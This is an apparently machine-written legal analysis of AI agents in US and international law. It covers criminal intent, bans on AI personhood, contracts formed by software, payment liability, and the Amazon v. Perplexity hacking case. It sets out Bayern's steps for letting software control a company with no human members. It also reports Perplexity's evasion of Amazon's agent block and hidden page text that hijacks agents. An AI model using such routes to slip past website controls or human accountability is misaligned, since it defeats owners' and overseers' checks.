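Even if a prosecutor proved that the agent intended the fraud, there would be no defendant unless another rule attributed that intention to a person or company. American law has such a rule for employees. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway company's conviction for what its staff had done. If courts extended this rule to software, the toner firm could be guilty of fraud even though no human in it had done anything wrong. DeMott notes that if the law treated AI agents as legal agents, it would also treat their principals as knowing the relevant facts that the agents know. The firm would then "know" that the password was stolen.

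Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the people who design, maintain and use an AI system behaved reasonably. This works well enough for defamation and copyright, the two applications they discuss, where the usual remedy is money. In criminal law, it could allow someone to be convicted of fraud for being careless. Their argument about liberty would then count against their proposal, because the defendant who might go to prison is a human being.

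A legislature could also write separate offences for agents that require no guilty mind. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this possibility, using the example of false statements made to obtain property. They reason that the public has more interest in whether agents make harmful false statements than in whether the agents are morally to blame. Such offences would give developers a definite standard to test against, but would not by themselves determine whom a court should punish.

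The intent gap is mainly limited to an agent's first, unexpected offence. If the manager finds out about the login and lets the agent carry on unchanged, the next offence may well be reckless. American courts also treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, so it would be unwise to tell an agent to get the toner and keep quiet about how. For the first offence, the dentist should get the money back, but it isn't obvious that anyone deserves punishment.

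### What legislators have done

California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, but did find that Air Canada had tried a similar one. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking a full-fare flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

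Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read AB 316 as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the dentist's case, the firm may not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and the two arguments rest on much the same facts. The dentist also still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, because AB 316 does not itself make defendants liable.

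The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that someone then uses for an unlawful purpose. The order names the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud.

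A president can set priorities for prosecutors but cannot create a crime or remove part of an existing crime's definition. All three statutes require some form of knowledge or intention. They clearly cover a hacker who sends an agent to steal data. They probably do not cover the toner firm, because nobody there intended the login, so the order does not close the intent gap.

Several states have instead denied AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property and go to court. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho's law also covers animals and inanimate objects, and that Utah's extends to weather and plants. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In SAN's *States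 rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Oklahoma representative Cody Maynard says that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would".

The status of Tennessee's bill is less clear. AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, but The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that in September a Kentucky legislator proposed a bill that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

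These laws change little for the dentist, who could not have sued the agent anyway. A later legislature can repeal them, so The Regulatory Review exaggerates when it criticises them for permanently closing the question of AI personhood. The laws also do not prevent courts from attributing an agent's conduct to a company. Gervais and Nay argue that attribution can achieve the practical results that supporters of AI personhood want, without giving software any legal status.

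### A company with no members

Laws against AI personhood may also miss a route that does not require anyone to recognise the software as a person. A company is already a legal person. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that existing American company law allows software to control one. The argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can settle most of its affairs in a private contract known as the operating agreement. Bayern's method has these steps:

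1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers the software, and any money it needs, to the company.
4. The person withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The last step is the most doubtful. Under a uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Another version of the scheme avoids the problem by making two LLCs members of each other before the human leaves.

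If the method works, the company can own property, make contracts and rely on default permission in its own name while software makes its decisions. The claim that an AI agent may do whatever no law forbids would then be nearly true as it stands. A law like Idaho's would not clearly prevent this, because the legal person is the company, not the software. An Ohio bill comes closer to preventing it because it would deny AI systems legal rights as managers and property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*.

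Matthew Scherer objected in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern misreads the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to accept an LLC with no members. The 90-day rule supports this objection, since it seems meant to allow time for finding a new member, not to let the LLC continue without one. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted that software could control companies but considered this dangerous. Criminals could use such companies, and states that compete for company registrations have little incentive to forbid them.

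Enforcement is also a problem. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. A memberless company might have no such officeholder. If such a company had run the toner agent, the dentist could sue it and collect whatever money it had, but there might be nobody to question about the password. The founder might still be liable, because an LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own negligence.

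There seems to be no well-documented case of anyone completing all of Bayern's steps, and no court appears to have ruled on such a company. Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed organisations that run on blockchain software to register as LLCs and leave their management to an algorithm, but these companies, unlike Bayern's, have members.

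## Contracts and payments made by agents

Around 2000, legislatures in the United States and several other countries passed statutes under which software can make a binding contract that no human has read. People who call agents legal until banned usually assume that no legislature has dealt with them yet, which is wrong in contract law. When a firm's agent buys toner cartridges, the permission is stronger than if the law were silent, because a statute expressly allows contracts of this kind. But the contract usually binds the firm even when the agent buys the wrong thing.

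### Statutes written for ordering machines

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for the states to enact. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract between them, even if no individual knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual, such as a shopper using a website's checkout. California and Massachusetts enacted both rules word for word, as FindLaw and the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* show.

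UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". The drafters had in mind a bookseller's website and a carmaker's computer that sends orders to a supplier. The toner agent fits the definition when it buys on its own. If the office manager approves each purchase first, the firm's side of the deal is closer to ordinary online shopping.

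Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. According to the official comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent because the agent is their tool, a view DeMott shares. If a firm's computer issues a purchase order when stock runs low, the order is the firm's. Attributing an order placed by the toner agent is much easier than attributing its use of a stolen password.

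The Act's drafters stressed its limits. They wrote it to remove obstacles to electronic commerce without changing the substance of contract law. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer their agreement from their conduct. It does not require a shop to sell to an automated buyer. Section 14 makes a contract between machines possible, but ordinary contract law still determines whether one exists and what its terms are.

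Congress passed a similar clause in the E-SIGN Act of June 2000. It bars anyone from denying effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, so long as the agent's action "is legally attributable to the person to be bound". This clause is weaker than section 14 because it removes only that one objection. Congress did not define "attributable", and TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, notes that the Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left attribution to the common law. E-SIGN matters most in New York, whose own statute neither provides for electronic agents nor prohibits them. Proskauer thinks a New York court might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA for guidance.

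### What the drafters left open in 1999

UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. In a comment on the definition, however, they considered that software might learn to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" during the useful life of the Act, and even devise new instructions for itself. Courts could then interpret the definition to recognise the new abilities. The comment makes it hard to argue that AI agents fall outside the Act, but it does not settle whether the user must bear the cost of everything such software does.

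According to TinyFish, a memorandum to the drafters proposed treating an agent's operations as the user's acts, but with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final Act contains no such list. In *Spirits in the Material World*, an article from the same period, Kerr preferred an approach based on agency law, in which the limits of an agent's authority can protect the person it acts for. The drafters instead left most errors to the existing law of mistake, under which the user's chances of relief depend largely on what the seller knew.

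Proskauer points out a further difficulty with the intention that a contract requires. According to a comment on section 14, this intention comes from the "programing and use of the machine". With a carmaker's ordering system, the same company set the stock levels and ran the program. With the toner agent, a developer trained the model and the firm gave it a task. Their intentions may differ, for example if the developer has trained the agent to favour a partner's shop. The shop can probably ignore any difference, because contract law judges a party mainly by how its conduct reasonably appears to the other side, and the firm's complaint would be against the developer.

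### The UNCITRAL model law and other revisions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed unexpected behaviour in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. This one expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can respond differently to the same input. Article 5 resembles section 14 of UETA. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing actions. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

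The guide UNCITRAL (2025) published with the text suggests identifying that person by asking, among other things, who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The toner firm is the obvious answer even if it runs the agent on the developer's servers.

Article 8 then offers the user a way out. The other party may not rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
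- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The article is optional because some negotiators thought a separate rule was unnecessary and feared it would interfere with national law on mistake. Countries can therefore adopt the model law's rule on attribution without its protection for the user.

American reformers have not moved to revise UETA. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the Act, has a committee on state governments' use of AI but none on electronic transactions, according to its spring 2026 list, *Study Committees*. The two drafting committees and five study committees it created in February 2026 do not concern the Act either, according to its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)*.

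UNCITRAL (2026) discusses combining its texts on electronic commerce into one. The Slaw article *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a new text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including the one on automated contracting.

Businesses need not wait for any of this if they can agree on rules between themselves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. It gives three possible definitions of an unexpected outcome: an action outside the limits written into the contract, one that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that departs from the settings the agent's user chose. The last definition suits the buyer best, but it makes the seller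 bear the risk of settings the seller may never have seen.

### Whose knowledge counts

Courts have rarely dealt with contracts that software made by mistake. The best-known judgment is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it through a program that priced its orders without human involvement, normally based on other traders' orders. Maxime Boonen, who wrote most of the program, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for when there were too few orders to base a price on.

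In April 2017 Quoine made an error while updating its systems, and its own trading program stopped placing orders. With few orders left on the market, Quoine's exchange software wrongly classed some customers who had borrowed to trade as short of collateral, and automatically bought ether on their behalf. It matched these purchases with B2C2's orders at the fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

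Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 must have known, but no human at B2C2 had been watching. The majority held that when deterministic programs make a contract, the court should look at the programmer's knowledge from the time of writing the program until the contract is made, because such programs do only what their programmers told them to do. Boonen had not chosen the fallback price in the belief that anyone who paid it would be making a mistake. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its own agreement by reversing the trades. B2C2 lost a separate claim for breach of trust. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought it would have been obvious to a reasonable trader who learned of the trades that something had gone badly wrong.

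The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent. Nobody programmed the toner agent to choose a particular shop, quantity or price, and the engineers who trained its model had never heard of the firm. The court confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, so a later court would be free to choose another test. Mance's test would be easier to use because it does not require finding someone who had the relevant thought.

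The small-claims ruling in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), about a chatbot's wrong advice on bereavement fares, is much narrower than its frequent citation in lawyers' discussions of agents suggests. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and the passenger had reasonably relied on it. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule, but Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

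*Moffatt* is a tort decision about bad advice from a chatbot that made no contract and spent no money. It supports the modest rule that a business is responsible for what its software tells customers, though the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. It is of little help to a firm that wants to cancel an order its own agent placed.

### Five hundred cartridges

Suppose the manager asks for five cartridges at $90 each, and the agent orders 500. The order comes to $45,000, and the shop's checkout accepts it within a second. Both businesses are in a state that has enacted UETA.

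The firm and the shop almost certainly have a contract. Under section 14, the firm cannot object that nobody reviewed the order, and under section 9, the order counts as the firm's own. The manager's $500 limit does not change this, because the shop never saw it and can normally rely on an order as placed. The firm's best hope at this stage is to withdraw the order before the shop accepts it. Many online shops state in their terms that an order is only an offer, which the shop accepts when it ships the goods. If this shop's terms say so, a manager who notices the mistake the same evening can still withdraw the offer.

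The firm might next turn to UETA's rule on errors in section 10. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws discussed a similar case, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer changes the number to 1,000. But the section gives such a buyer little help without an agreed procedure for detecting errors, which few online shoppers have. If the parties had agreed on one and only the buyer followed it, the buyer could escape an error that the procedure would have caught. For example, if the shop had promised to telephone about any order above 50 cartridges and failed to do so, the firm could probably cancel.

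Section 10 also protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This rule does not cover the toner order, because the agent made the error and the manager never dealt with the shop's software. According to the comments, an electronic agent's own mistake is a "system error", which falls outside the rule. Even if the manager had typed 500 by accident, the rule would not apply, because the manager would have been dealing with the firm's own agent. The Arizona Legislature's enacted version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, has the same limit.

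The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the rule more generously and suggests that people can avoid purchases made by their shopping agents if they had no chance to correct an error. That reading might work if the consumer made a mistake when instructing the agent and a court regarded the agent as belonging to its developer. It is hard to reconcile with the comments when the agent misread a clear instruction.

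The remaining ground for cancelling is the law of mistake. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law, a party who alone was mistaken can cancel if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and seriously affected the bargain, and the party does not bear the risk of it. In addition, either enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

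Whether the shop should have noticed the error depends partly on the firm's past orders. If the firm has bought five cartridges every few months for years, a sales clerk who saw an order for 500 would suspect a mistake. When only software handles the order, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable shop would have programmed its checkout to question a hundredfold increase. The question is harder when the customer is new, because an order for 500 cartridges would not be unusual from a university. The shop would also argue that the firm took the risk when it let software buy without a limit on quantity.

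The reasoning in *Quoine* would favour the shop, because its programmers knew nothing about this buyer. Under UNCITRAL's Article 8, the result would depend on what each side could have expected. Publicity about agents' mistakes makes it harder for the firm to claim that it could not have expected the order, but also harder for the shop to claim that it had no reason to be suspicious.

If the firm cannot cancel, it may still owe much less than $45,000. When a buyer refuses goods that the seller can resell, American sales law generally lets the seller recover its loss on the resale and its costs, or sometimes its lost profit, rather than the full price. The shop may also accept a return to keep a customer. A consumer in the European Union could cancel more easily than the firm, because EU law allows consumers to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

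The firm could try to recover the rest from the developer, which is better placed to prevent such errors, but Proskauer found that the terms of early agent devices disclaimed responsibility for the products' actions and required users to cover claims against the maker. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms that are hidden or grossly unfair, but a business that knowingly accepted them has a weak case. The user will therefore probably bear most of the loss from a mistaken order, unless the seller had good reason to notice the mistake.

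### Terms that nobody read

Even an order for the right number of cartridges can include unwelcome terms, such as a yearly subscription or a clause that sends disputes to arbitration. In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) asks which terms govern such a purchase, what act counts as accepting them and when acceptance happens. The manager may have given the instruction a week earlier, before the agent had chosen a shop, and may never see the checkout page.

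American courts usually enforce standard online terms because the customer had a fair chance to read them. Patel argues that this reasoning is weaker when the customer never saw the page where the terms appeared, though the terms are no harsher than before. Section 14 limits this argument because a contract can form even if no individual reviewed the terms. Patel expects courts to apply familiar rules and advises businesses to keep a time-stamped copy of the terms and a log that separates what the user instructed from what the agent inferred.

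A few countries have legislated on this. Under Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011, online at ICT Policy Africa), a party who uses an electronic agent is generally bound whether or not it reviewed the terms. But a party who deals with an electronic agent is bound only if a person representing that party could have reviewed the terms before the contract was formed. South Africa's 2002 statute has a very similar rule.

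Both parts of the rule apply to the toner firm because its electronic agent deals with another, the shop's checkout. The Act makes the first part subject to the second, so the firm would not be bound by terms that no human could have seen in time, but it would probably be bound by terms that the shop displayed on a public page, even if nobody at the firm looked at them. This gives shops a reason to publish their terms before checkout.

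Uganda's Act also has a puzzlingly worded rule for when an agent makes a material error in dealing directly with a person. Under it, no contract forms "unless" several conditions are met, including that the agent's side reports the error promptly. Similar conditions in section 10 of UETA let someone avoid a contract, but under Uganda's text, read literally, meeting them preserves the contract.

### When a payment is unauthorised

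Contract law determines what the firm owes the shop, but not whether a bank or card company must refund the payment. American law divides the loss differently for each payment method. The agent itself bears no liability, as Hoppe notes in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (2026).

The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder receives no benefit. The limit also covers business cards, though larger businesses can agree to different terms. It would have protected the dental practice if the toner agent had charged a card stored in the dentist's account.

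It probably does not protect the toner firm from the order for 500 cartridges. If the agent is a tool, the firm used its own card and no other person was involved. If a court instead treated the developer as the person using the card, the firm had given at least apparent authority by handing over the card details. A cardholder who keeps the goods has also received a benefit. Consumers can separately dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, but this helps little when the shop has delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

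The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the Act, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. This excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or code, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. A consumer who lends a card to a friend for groceries must therefore bear the loss if the friend buys a television. A user who gives an agent a debit card and a spending limit is in much the same position. The user may be able to rely on the limit in a claim against the developer, but the bank does not have to enforce a limit it did not know about.

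Neither statute was written for an agent that a stranger has taken over. If hidden text on a fraudulent page makes a consumer's agent send money to a criminal, the consumer could argue that the criminal started the transfer without any authority. The bank would reply that the consumer's own tool sent the instruction, so the payment should be treated like one the consumer was tricked into sending, which banks generally need not refund. The consumer's argument seems better because the consumer made no decision about the payment, but the Act's wording does not settle the point.

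The toner firm has no such argument for its bank account, because the Act covers only consumers. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and its business customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order that passes it generally counts as the customer's, even if nobody at the firm authorised it. An exception covers outsiders who did not get their access from the firm, but it will rarely apply to an agent that holds the firm's credentials. The Uniform Law Commission's new joint committee is studying how this article allocates losses from fraudulent wire transfers.

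Payment companies can prevent some of these disputes. The security check that OpenAI's wallet requires for each purchase would have shown the manager a total of $45,000. The Future of Privacy Forum describes other safeguards, such as limits on the size of purchases and protocols that tell the seller the limits of an agent's authority. If the shop receives such a limit and ignores it, the firm can argue more convincingly that the shop had reason to know of the mistake. But Proskauer warns that people who grow used to their agents may approve purchases without reviewing the details.

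### The European human step

European Union law requires a check of this kind for many online payments. The second Payment Services Directive demands strong customer authentication, which means at least two independent proofs of identity from different categories: something the customer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). For an online payment, the proof must also be tied to the specific amount and payee, and the customer must be able to see both. A manager who has to confirm a payment of €45,000 on a phone will probably notice that something is wrong. The check would be less likely to catch the mistake if an agent bought the wrong model of cartridge at the expected price.

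An agent with access to the manager's password and phone could in principle complete the check itself, but that would defeat the check's purpose, and customers have a legal duty to keep their credentials safe. An agent paying without a human present therefore needs an exemption or a mandate. Banks may skip the check for payments of up to €30, within a running limit, and for payees on the customer's trusted list. They may also skip it for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for payments that their analysis rates as low risk.

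Under a mandate, the customer completes strong authentication once, and the seller then starts later payments under that agreement. This suits a toner subscription better than a shopping agent, because the firm has no agreement with a shop its agent has just found. The agent may then have to prepare the purchase and leave final approval to the manager.

A missing check also changes who bears the loss. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, and if it did not require strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss unless the customer acted fraudulently. A customer who gave a mandate without an exact amount can claim a refund within eight weeks if the seller took more than the customer could reasonably have expected, given past spending. A household that buys two cartridges a year would have a strong claim if its agent ordered 500. The toner firm might have no such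 right, because banks can exclude it in contracts with business customers. In November 2025, the EU reached a political agreement on a regulation to replace these parts of the directive.

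## Agents on other people's websites

To buy something online, an agent has to use the seller's website, and the site's owner may not want it there. In the United States, the main dispute has been whether an agent that uses a site against the owner's wishes breaks the federal law against hacking. In August 2026, an appeals court held that the developer of one such agent probably had not broken that law. Owners still have other ways to keep agents out, and Amazon is already using them.

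### The law against hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is a criminal statute, but businesses can also sue under it. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, by the law firm Cooley, lists what a website owner has to prove:

- The defendant intentionally accessed a computer. According to the Supreme Court, access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder or database.
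- The defendant had no authorisation, or went beyond it.
- The defendant obtained information in this way. Reading a customer's order history would be enough.
- The computer was a "protected computer". This includes any computer used in interstate commerce, and so almost every online shop.
- The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

A shop that wants to stop the toner agent can easily prove the third and fourth elements. The fifth is harder to prove because loss under the statute mainly means the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, not sales lost to a rival. When Ryanair sued Booking.com over automated access to Ryanair's website, a jury found in 2024 that Booking.com had broken the Act, but the judge set the verdict aside because Ryanair had not proved enough loss. Most arguments about agents, though, concern the first two elements: who accessed the computer, and whose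 permission counts.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the precedent that helps website owners most. Power ran a website that combined a person's social media accounts in one place. Its users gave it their Facebook passwords, and it sent messages through Facebook on their behalf. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power got around the block. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that Power had no authorisation once it had received the letter, whatever its users had agreed to. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank, which may throw them out despite the friend's permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied the rule to AI agents before Amazon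 sued Perplexity.

Two later cases narrowed the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he was entitled to use that database, and a bad motive does not make permitted access a violation of the Act. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a data company had copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that this was probably not access "without authorization", since anyone could see the profiles without a password. But according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

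After these cases, a developer whose agent only read a shop's public pages was fairly safe under the CFAA. The developer was in a much weaker position if the agent entered customers' password-protected accounts after the shop's owner had told the developer to stop.

### Comet in the Amazon store

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began before the Comet browser. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had earlier shopped for customers through Perplexity-managed Amazon accounts, which could make returns difficult. According to Amazon, Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms, but Amazon detected Comet there in August 2025.

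Comet runs on the user's own computer, like any other browser, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. The law firm WSGR, drawing on the court's description, explains how the two work together. Suppose the office manager asks the Assistant to find toner on Amazon:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with what the manager asked for.
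3. The servers work out the next step, such as clicking on a particular cartridge, and send an instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends Amazon the resulting request.

Perplexity's servers therefore direct the Assistant's steps, but only the manager's computer ever communicates with Amazon.

To Amazon, such a visit can look like a person shopping. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in this string, and that doing so would have let Amazon block it. Amazon instead identified Comet by a digital fingerprint and blocked it. Perplexity then released an update to evade the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon, Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

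Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. In its complaint, Amazon calls Perplexity an intruder and says it makes no difference that the trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025).

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News). This followed the reasoning of *Power Ventures*, though she thought the question was a close one. The order, which never took effect, barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and, according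 to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), required Perplexity to delete the customer data they had collected there. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold within about a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The Ninth Circuit's answer

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added, in remarks published by Stockopedia, that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". If the panel had adopted the analogy of a borrowed key, Amazon would probably have won, because in the *Power Ventures* analogy the bank could turn away a visitor who had one.

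The panel instead held, in a ruling of 4 August 2026 by Judge Milan Smith, that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the Assistant merely helps. It rejected three alternatives. Perplexity did not access the computers directly, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's. The Assistant did not access them in its own right, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and "whoever" refers to persons. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person", the court wrote. Perplexity also did not access them through the Assistant, because receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself count as access.

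The last of these conclusions is the most open to dispute, because a company whose servers choose what to click could reasonably be said to be using the browser as its tool. In dealing with *Power Ventures*, the court observed that the earlier judges had mostly discussed authorisation and said little about who gained access. Power's own systems had also caused messages to appear on Facebook, whereas every request to Amazon came from a user's computer.

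The court supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied to Amazon's civil suit because the words of the CFAA must mean the same in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity had violated the statute, the users who gave it access might have been helping with a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to expose shoppers to prosecution. Amazon's claim under Californian law failed for the same reason. This part of the ruling is less convincing, since the Californian statute also covers anyone who knowingly "causes" a computer to be accessed without permission, which describes what Perplexity's servers do fairly well.

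Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. They reasoned that a customer who gets a poor deal through the Assistant will blame the Assistant. They found little evidence of a security risk, and thought that barring the Assistant would leave shoppers with fewer options and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", the court wrote, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the judges also did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The decision concerned only a preliminary injunction, so a trial with more evidence could end differently. The ruling also does not bind courts outside the Ninth Circuit's territory.

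Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven of the court's judges. The court refused on 10 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision only partly supports the claim that an agent may do whatever its user may do. The court treated the Assistant as having no legal existence apart from the user, so it did not consider whether the Assistant had its own permission, and it did not hold that the Assistant inherits the user's. That reasoning protects Perplexity, but it also means that only the user has entered the website.

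### A different design

Many agents don't work like Comet. OpenAI's Operator, for example, browsed from a computer that OpenAI hosted while the user watched remotely. If the toner agent works this way, the developer's machine logs in to the shop and requests the pages, so the developer lacks the main fact on which Perplexity won. The shop could then argue, as Facebook did, that the developer accessed its site after being told to stay out. The shop would still have to prove the other elements, including the $5,000 loss, and its public pages would remain open under *hiQ*.

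WSGR therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. This is sound legal advice, but it makes liability depend on a distinction that matters little to the shop, which receives much the same clicks either way. It may also be worse for security, because an agent inside the user's everyday browser can often reach email, bank and work accounts the user has left open. Hidden text on a fraudulent page can then do more damage.

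A second change would be an agent that makes more of the decisions. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon gave the example of a user who tells Comet to "order paper towels". MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports Amazon's argument that Perplexity's software then decides to enter the Amazon store, presents the stored login and clicks through the secured pages, although "the user never chose to visit the Amazon store". The office manager's instruction to restock toner for under $500 is the same kind of instruction because it names no shop.

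The CFAA requires *intentional* access, and it is hard to say that the manager intended to enter a website the manager had never heard of. The user could reply that sending someone shopping means accepting whichever shop they choose. The developer did not know about the visit either. A court might decide that the developer's software chose the website and hold the developer responsible, or it might find that nobody had the necessary intention and reject the CFAA claim. The Ninth Circuit's opinion describes a user who directs the Assistant to find an item on Amazon, so it does not settle the point.

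An agent that set its own goals would be even less like a tool operated by its user. If it opened a trade account unprompted because toner might become scarce, the user would not have chosen the shop or asked for a purchase. Cooley reads the ruling as leaving liability possible where an agent has greater autonomy or the developer has greater control over it.

Nobody knows where that line is. Commenting on the ruling alongside McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG. If the user is always the one who acts, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued only the brokers. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what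 each developer does for its users, and he expects this to bring inconsistent results and high legal costs.

### The owner's terms and the user's tools

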